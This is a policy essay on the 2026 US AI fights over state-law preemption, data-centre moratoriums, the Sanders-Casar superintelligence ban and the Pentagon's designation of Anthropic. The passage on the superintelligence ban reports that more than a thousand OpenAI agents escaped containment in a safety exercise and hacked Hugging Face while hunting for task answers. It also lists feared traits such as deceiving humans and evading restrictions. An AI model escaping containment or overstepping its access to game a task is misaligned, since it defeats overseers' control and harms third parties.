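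That warning was a problem for the many parents' groups that want to be able to hold a company liable in court if its chatbot harms a child. Blackburn had published her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird found it broadly in line with the White House's priorities but different on copyright and developers' liability. The draft would also have repealed Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn was willing to accept a national standard, but only in exchange for much more than the White House would concede.

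Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* found Republicans divided on these points within a week. Hawley wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors and called a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive products "hugely significant", while Representative Kat Cammack of Florida played the verdict down. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, still hoped for a bill that year. The framework offered longtermists almost nothing, and EPIC dismissed it as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

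### The Great American AI Act

The first serious offer to longtermists came from the House on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them, including Scott Peters, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls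 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive, but Trahan's office is the better authority on its own draft.

The draft was, on paper, stricter than any of the state laws it would replace. Like SB 53, it applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and made them publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It required two audits a year instead of the one required by Illinois, and the auditors had to be private organisations licensed by CAISI, the federal testing body. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

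This was close to the bargain Leicht had recommended after the moratorium failed. He wanted safety advocates to accept preemption in return for federal rules on frontier models, and thought the technology investors around Trump should offer that deal while they still could. If the two sides kept fighting, he argued, populists with a poor grasp of the technology would end up in charge of AI policy, and they might slow the adoption of useful AI while doing little to prevent catastrophe. He also pointed out that the investors' influence had always rested on expertise and money rather than voters, so it would shrink as the public began to care about AI.

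Most safety groups still rejected the offer. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a maximum for state protections rather than a minimum. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control and defended its audits, but thought its protections were too weak to justify the authority it took from the states.

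Safety groups had sound reasons to refuse a bill stronger than the laws they had won. CAISI's authority would have ended after three years, so the main federal safeguard might have lapsed just as states regained their powers and had to start again. Until then, enforcement would have been left to an administration that disliked regulation. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without enough federal staff the bill was "just words on paper". State attorneys general could have brought cases, but the federal government could have halted any of them by filing its own. Safety groups also needed their allies for later fights, and those allies would have gained much less from the deal.

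Unions and other progressives were harsher. The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union answered with a "hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the industry. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". This overstates the case, because the draft exempted laws on the use of AI. She warned that the bill would let big technology companies shape enforcement through the courts. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of them had helped to release it.

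Supporters of preemption were also divided. NetChoice, a lobbying group for technology companies, liked the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", which was meant to win over safety groups. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, Axios reported. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". The reaction confirmed what Revanur had said a week before the draft appeared, that the industry, the White House and the trade associations could not agree on how much to concede.

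### From a ceiling to a floor

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower proposal, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes it as part of the same broader framework. Its preemption clause would cover transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas, but could keep general laws, rules for people who use AI, and laws protecting minors.

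The three frontier safety laws, all named in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), were targets, but training-data laws such as California's no longer were. The clause itself is less clear than the summary, because a court might read the word "new" as freezing state law where it stands instead of cancelling existing laws. Either way, longtermists would now lose their own state laws while progressives and the populist right kept most of theirs, roughly the reverse of what had happened in Colorado.

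Trahan changed position after Democrats won the House in the November elections. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law, so they would get little of what they wanted from a single standard. Somebody would also have to decide whether, for example, a 72-hour deadline with a small fine is more protective than a 15-day deadline with a large one.

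The 2027 defence bill shows that the main argument over preemption has moved elsewhere. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a water projects act and a forestry bill as well as military provisions, so its managers were willing to accept unrelated measures. None of its nine divisions is about AI or state law, although one is a catch-all for "Other Matters". Nine days earlier, Broadband Breakfast had identified Trump's order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposal as the past year's main attempts at preemption, and expected the question to pass to the new House in January.

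### Why opponents who disagree can unite

Progressives, longtermists and the populist right want states to pass different laws. Paxton wants Texas to keep regulation light, with firm protection for children. Progressives want rules against biased hiring software, which many of Paxton's voters would consider ideological meddling. Longtermists want audits of a handful of companies, most of them in California. In a May 2025 letter to the White House, Christian ministers asked for AI to accelerate "responsibly", whereas a few longtermists and progressives want a pause.

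The groups can oppose preemption without settling any of these disagreements. Among the 50 state legislatures, conservatives can win in Texas, unions in New York and safety groups in California. They would have to bargain with one another over a single federal law, and each would expect to lose something. In the political scientists' terms, the groups' deep beliefs differ enormously, but for now they all prefer the same instrument, state law.

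Many on the right value the power of the states in itself. Greene argued that "federalism must be preserved" whatever the subject. Others object on religious grounds to what the industry is attempting. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that he considers building something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Steinhauser traces evangelical doubts to the belief that nothing should supersede people made in God's image. An atheist who expects a misaligned superintelligence could sign the same letter for secular reasons.

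An alliance that only has to oppose a proposal can be split by offers to some of its members. Each attempt at preemption included such an offer: exemptions for musicians and children in 2025, parental controls in March 2026, and audits in June. Blackburn briefly accepted, and Steinhauser came fairly close. Revanur credits the alliance's survival to active coordination and trust, and Encode and ARI certainly worked at both, but two other causes probably mattered at least as much. Opponents had little reason to trust later offers because preemption had first been proposed with nothing in return. And as AI became less popular, voting against preemption became the easier choice.

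### Would state rules lose the race with China?

The main argument for preemption has hardly changed since the moratorium. Trump's order described a race with adversaries in which American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, asked Weigel whether people would rather have the United States or China in control of AI. His question assumes that state safety rules would change who wins, which is the point in dispute.

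*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, rejects three assumptions behind the argument for dropping safety rules: that the country that moves fastest will gain a lasting lead, that the rules slow companies down substantially, and that the speed gained by dropping them will make the country safer on balance.

On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. But the figures compare how often people prefer the top models' answers in blind tests, which is a poor guide to skill at cyberattacks or research, and at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. A hawk could also reply that if America's lead is only a few months, a rule that delays its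 companies by that long would eliminate it. The disagreement then depends on how much the rules slow companies down.

Here Abiri relies largely on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found its effects on competitiveness generally small. His claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" is overstated, because BYD also owes a great deal to Chinese subsidies. The state laws provide better evidence for his side. SB 53 requires documents that many companies were already producing. A developer with $500 million in revenue can afford the staff to write them, and smaller firms are exempt from the main duties. Trump complained that a company cannot be expected to get "50 Approvals", but none of the three frontier laws requires approval. The federal Commerce Department caused the longest known interruption to an American frontier model when it kept Anthropic's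 best models off the market for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

His third point is that a race without rules harms security. He expects more cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and finally systems that nobody can control. He says deregulation would "guarantee" this loss of control, but nobody can know that. Some safety rules, though, directly protect the American lead, since a model gives America no lead if Chinese hackers can steal it. SB 53 and the Great American AI Act both call for developers to explain how they guard unreleased models against theft.

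The best case for one national standard does not depend on competition with China. A company trains one frontier model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build a separate one for each state. California's rules therefore bind companies and customers everywhere, though only Californians elect the legislators who write them. Federal officials can also see classified intelligence about weapons and hackers that state officials cannot. Overlapping duties create some waste even when each is reasonable. A company subject to both New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day one must prepare two reports about the same accident. As more states add their own audits, compliance costs will grow, and the states with the strictest rules will in effect decide for the rest.

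That is a good argument for replacing several frontier safety laws with a strong federal one. It does not justify what Congress first considered, a ten-year ban without accompanying federal rules. It also has little bearing on laws about children's chatbots or hiring software, since companies already adapt products and employment practices to local law. There is also little sign that states in general want to obstruct AI. Migineishvili and her colleagues studied reports from 18 states' AI committees and found that the committees consistently stressed the benefits over the risks, and often discussed the risks only briefly.

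## Data centre moratoriums and the proposal to ban superintelligence

In March 2023, Timnit Gebru and other progressive researchers dismissed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI training as a distraction from present harms. Three years later, Bernie Sanders quoted the letter approvingly in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. By September 2026, he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to ban superintelligence. Longtermists had found allies with a mass following, but those allies also had other aims. Some safety advocates would not endorse the ban.

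### What the data centre bill would stop

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium on 25 March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including finishing those already under construction. Existing centres could keep running, and companies could still train models in them. But replacing old chips with better ones would probably count as an upgrade, so the country's supply of AI computing power would more or less stop growing.

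The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. The second test does not mention AI, so it could cover a scientific supercomputer. The bill does not exempt the armed forces.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, after checking that they did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. (In June, Sanders proposed sharing it through a public fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest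 AI companies.) New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive a subsidy. Local communities could reject them, and any that went ahead would have to create union jobs.

No law could fully guarantee some of what the bill requires. A large new user of electricity can affect prices across a region, and nobody knows how to prevent all job losses from a technology that many industries are adopting. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim complains that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective", and quotes the policy analyst Nat Purser, who called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag".

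The bill is easier to defend as a bargaining tool. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted to allow time for strong federal rules. AI companies currently benefit when Congress does nothing. Under the moratorium, they could not expand until Congress acted, so their lobbyists would have a reason to help write a law. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting its conditions, but repeal would also need a majority in each chamber and, in practice, 60 senators.

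The bill also requires the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water and electricity use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits, though the bill specifies no fine for building despite the moratorium. The reports would be useful even without a moratorium, because arguments about a proposed data centre often depend on figures that only its owner has.

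WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Hashim gave it "virtually zero chance of becoming law".

### Two justifications for one bill

Sanders presented the moratorium as a pause in AI development itself. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, gives the aim as "to ensure the safety of humanity". According to PC Gamer, he said at the launch that AI and robotics would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, the environment and "even our very survival".

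Ocasio-Cortez talked about harms that people could already see. When she introduced the House version in June, she began with immigration agents using AI companies' tools to watch Americans, then turned to sexual deepfakes of women and children, and then to data centre construction, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Hashim noted that when she used the word "existential" in March, she was referring to problems like these and electricity costs, not to the possibility that everyone might die.

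The bill's formal findings include both arguments but give more weight to jobs. They list ten warnings about AI, mostly from executives and billionaires. Six are mainly about jobs, and only Geoffrey Hinton's, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", is plainly about extinction. A second list quotes people who have called for regulation or a pause. Two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had said they would favour slowing down if other countries did too. The moratorium would apply whether or not other countries followed, so neither man had endorsed such a measure.

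Two politicians can easily share a bill on these terms, since each gets the conditions that matter to their supporters. Ocasio-Cortez's version has the larger public audience on data centres. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. The issue has also reached the populist right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says Sanders and Steve Bannon have found common cause against data centres.

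### China and the Democrats who want the investment

Hawks object that a moratorium would stop construction only in America, while China kept building. They argue that computing power is America's main advantage, so Congress would be giving up what export controls are meant to protect. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would also be limited to the computing power they already had.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to address this in the bill by requiring the commerce secretary to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI use to any country without laws comparable to the ones the bill demands of Congress. The ban would also discourage American companies from moving construction abroad, because they could not take American hardware with them. But "comparable" laws would have to cover union jobs, subsidies and community vetoes as well as safety. Probably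 no country has all of these, so Britain and Japan would lose access along with China.

This answer is stronger than the bill's critics usually admit. Huawei makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, so China would struggle to replace American chips quickly. But the answer gets weaker with time, because China would keep the chips it has and continue improving its factories while America's stock stayed frozen and its allies looked for another supplier. Hashim calls the export ban a stopgap at best and points out that the bill contains nothing about reaching an international treaty. The hawks' objection would be much weaker if both countries had agreed to stop.

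Most Democrats in Congress have not backed the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House, where the party had more than 200 members. Many moderates want the investment. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania welcomed Amazon's plan in 2025 to spend $20 billion on data centres in his state. Data centres bring a state construction work and tax revenue, and regulators can deal with electricity prices by making the owners pay for the power plants and lines they need. That would meet one of the moratorium's conditions without halting construction, but not the condition on the safety of AI models, which no state utility regulator can judge.

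Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have also mostly chosen regulation over a halt. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Days earlier, Gavin Newsom had signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Progressives wanted them to go further. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

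### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". By September, Sanders had a kind of evidence that longtermists had lacked in 2023 and 2024. Over the summer, the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a task. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office. The announcement also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous, and presents the bill as a way to make them keep those promises.

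The permanent ban depends on a definition of superintelligence that changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill they introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. A machine that only equalled people would have been illegal under the first version but not under this part of the second. Under either version, much would depend on which people officials compared a system with, since models already beat most people at many written tests. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

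Alongside the ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which Stan says the sponsors define as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's executive order and California's safety law. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, at about twice the bill's threshold, so the definition would cover every recent frontier model. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund them.

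After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The leaders of the congressional left were now proposing a stricter form of the licensing that longtermists had asked for in 2023 and Biden had not granted.

### The precursor traits

The most far-reaching part of the bill is a separate ban on systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed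 by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside the company that made it.

Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current products. Its best evidence comes from Sanders and Casar themselves, who wrote in September that today's models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research.

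The magazine is right about the wording. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", but a general-purpose model that helps chemists may also help somebody design a weapon. A supporter might say that the sponsors want today's most dangerous models gone, and that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities so that companies could offer safer versions. This assumes that engineers can remove those capabilities and leave the others intact. Finding security holes in a network to repair them takes much the same skill as breaking in, and nobody has a reliable way to make a language model incapable of deceiving people.

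The penalties make the vague wording more worrying. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing punishments for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their first summary of the bill also included a "corporate death penalty", under which an offending company would lose its right to exist. According to Reason, criminal liability extends to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Since the bill bans possession, a researcher who keeps a copy of a powerful open model might also face prosecution. The nuclear comparison works poorly because inspectors can test whether a metal is enriched uranium, but a model may show a dangerous ability only months after its release, when somebody finds the right way to use it.

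By November Casar was also calling for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. He posted "Ban RSI" on X and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Such a bill would leave existing chatbots alone and address the process that longtermists fear most. It would also need to define the term, which the September bill uses only once and without a definition. Engineers at every large laboratory already use AI to write code for the next model, so the definition would have to specify how much automation is allowed.

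### Who supported the ban

Some of the bill's first supporters worked for the companies it would restrict. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement that the technology might turn out wonderfully or terribly and that nobody should gamble on the result. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

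Some established advocates of regulation did not fully support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had come fairly close to accepting federal preemption in June, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry's claims, had urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he still wanted one and thought a pause of several years might be necessary, but he opposed a permanent ban that applied to America alone.

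Opponents of regulation rejected the whole idea. In a statement published on the day of the announcement, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, said the ban would sacrifice medical advances, productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). These would be real losses if the ban covers present models. The argument is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, because most of the benefits Castro listed could come from much less capable systems.

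China dominated the debate even more than it had in March, because President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week. Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, which is an improvement on the moratorium. Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan did not give up American missiles first and hope that Moscow would follow, so his example supports a joint ban with inspections, which some of the most alarmed hawks would accept, rather than a unilateral one.

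The bill cannot pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The lawsuit to halt development

The consumer group Public Citizen turned to the courts, a route that needs no votes. On 12 November 2026, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for an order to block further development of the most advanced models. According to the Claims Journal report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

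Sanders had used the same kind of warnings in his findings, but they could be more useful in court. A company cannot easily claim that it never foresaw a danger its chief executive has described in public. Using the warnings to prove a violation would be difficult, because executives mostly said that future systems might be dangerous, and a judge would have to decide that building the next model is an unfair practice now.

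The plaintiffs must also show that the practice cost them money or property, as California's main unfair competition law requires of private plaintiffs. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff to deal with the problem, which helps groups like Public Citizen. Judges may still refuse to settle a question of national economic policy under a consumer statute. If the case reaches trial, it could force companies to hand over internal documents about risk, even if the plaintiffs lose.

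### Is safety the junior partner?

A week after the moratorium's launch, Hashim argued that traditional AI safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the movement against AI. He drew on Anton Leicht, who had earlier urged safety advocates to bargain with the industry. Leicht reasons that environmental and labour groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks", and so will get their way whenever the aims conflict. Hashim added that Sanders, now 85, talks about extinction at length but seems likely to hand leadership of the movement to Ocasio-Cortez, who does not. Safety advocates and progressives had already backed different candidates in primaries in North Carolina and California.

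The distrust is mutual. Faiz Shakir, a Sanders adviser, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people committed to a pause. His charge applies much more to the people around Coefficient Giving, who tend to want Anthropic to lead the field, than to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which wants development to stop.

Many on the left also doubt that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, suggested that some left-wing critics see the technology industry as shallow and thieving, and find it hard to admit that it has made something that will change the world. Ball is not sympathetic to these critics, but progressives who spent years dismissing talk of superintelligence as marketing do have an awkward change of position to explain.

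Hashim's forecast looked weaker by autumn than it had in April. The September ban is almost entirely about catastrophe, and its sponsors' first summary does not mention electricity bills, water or unions. The chairman of the Progressive Caucus backed it. But Ocasio-Cortez was not one of its two lead sponsors, and progressives have not yet had to choose between their aims. AI companies could offer to build their own power plants, hire union labour and pay into a public fund if Congress dropped federal review of their models. The moratorium's text would rule out that deal because it requires every condition to be met, but a Democratic House majority with building unions to satisfy might well accept it.

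Hashim did not conclude that safety advocates should stay away. He thought it was optimistic, "if not naive", to expect Washington to adopt strong rules designed by experts, and he thought populism might be the only way to get catastrophic risk considered at all. A reader who writes the newsletter *One Thousand Means* replied in a comment that cheap electricity and secure jobs do not conflict with preventing extinction. The reader argued that people believe Sanders on extinction because they know he is not trying to promote the industry, and that safety advocates should earn similar trust by supporting causes that matter to the left.

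That advice is sensible, but populism is not the only route. Longtermists won three state safety laws with actors, parents and some help from Anthropic, and hawks have got the chip bills most of the way through Congress. The left can offer voters, which neither of those alliances had in large numbers. In exchange, longtermists would have to support a moratorium on data centre construction that many of them consider badly designed, and risk making a fear that Steve Bannon shares look like a left-wing cause.

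## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Longtermists and progressives again took the same side in early 2026, in a dispute over how the armed forces could use AI. Anthropic, the AI company closest to the longtermists, would not let the Defense Department use its model Claude for two purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who, like the hawks, wants the military to adopt AI quickly, responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether he could do so.

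### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision.

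Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department or a contractor has installed it.

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most restrictions but kept those two. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI contracts. That month an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, took this as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

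Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as too dangerous to keep using and too valuable to give up.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, which he accused of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

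### What the designation does in law

Hegseth used two laws that let the department exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Congress wrote the older one with hostile governments and saboteurs in mind, and neither had been used against an American company over a contract dispute before.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
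| **Enacted** | 2010 | 2018 |
| **Danger covered** | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| **Effect on Anthropic** | No supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | No Claude in the department's information systems, including through contractors |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
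| **Latest ruling** | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 provided no basis for the presidential ban across all agencies or the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. These bans were more damaging because a bank or software company with one small military contract might have had to give up Claude altogether. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

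### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin, sitting in San Francisco, blocked all the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the department's evidence consisted of a four-page memo by Michael. By then the department's lawyers had largely abandoned his claim that Anthropic might have a secret way into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that the department could not trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids. She did not require the department to buy Claude.

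The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start, declining in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the department in September. His opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military needs new versions to keep up, so the company could build its own limits into a future model. Katsas also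 rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words such as "sabotage", must involve deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Katsas's reading seems alarmingly broad, since every AI company shapes its models through training.

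Much of the conflict between the rulings comes from the different wording of the two laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts did disagree about retaliation. Katsas's explanation is believable for a decision to stop buying Claude, because the department might well have dropped a supplier that quietly refused the same clause. It is less convincing for the public threats and the attempted boycott, which were part of the case before Lin and went far beyond choosing another supplier.

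Michael therefore had good grounds to say on 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, that Anthropic was still a designated risk, since the second designation had never been suspended. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases on which to base a prediction. The request was still pending in late November.

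### The case for the department

Hegseth's main argument is that the elected government should decide how the military uses Anthropic's software. Voters elect a president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance into statute, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Amodei. Arms manufacturers do not normally choose which targets their missiles hit. If Anthropic can forbid a lawful operation because it disapproves, another supplier could refuse to let its software help defend Taiwan.

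The department also worries that Anthropic's limits could disrupt military operations. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to phone the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would not have time to do that. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer added that Anthropic might announce further limits later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

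Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the argument more moderately than Hegseth. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

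These are good reasons to buy from another supplier but much weaker reasons for the designation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and the department had worked under the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. It also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract permitted. If so, Anthropic could have accepted Hegseth's terms without removing the risk he said he was addressing.

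### The case for Anthropic's limits

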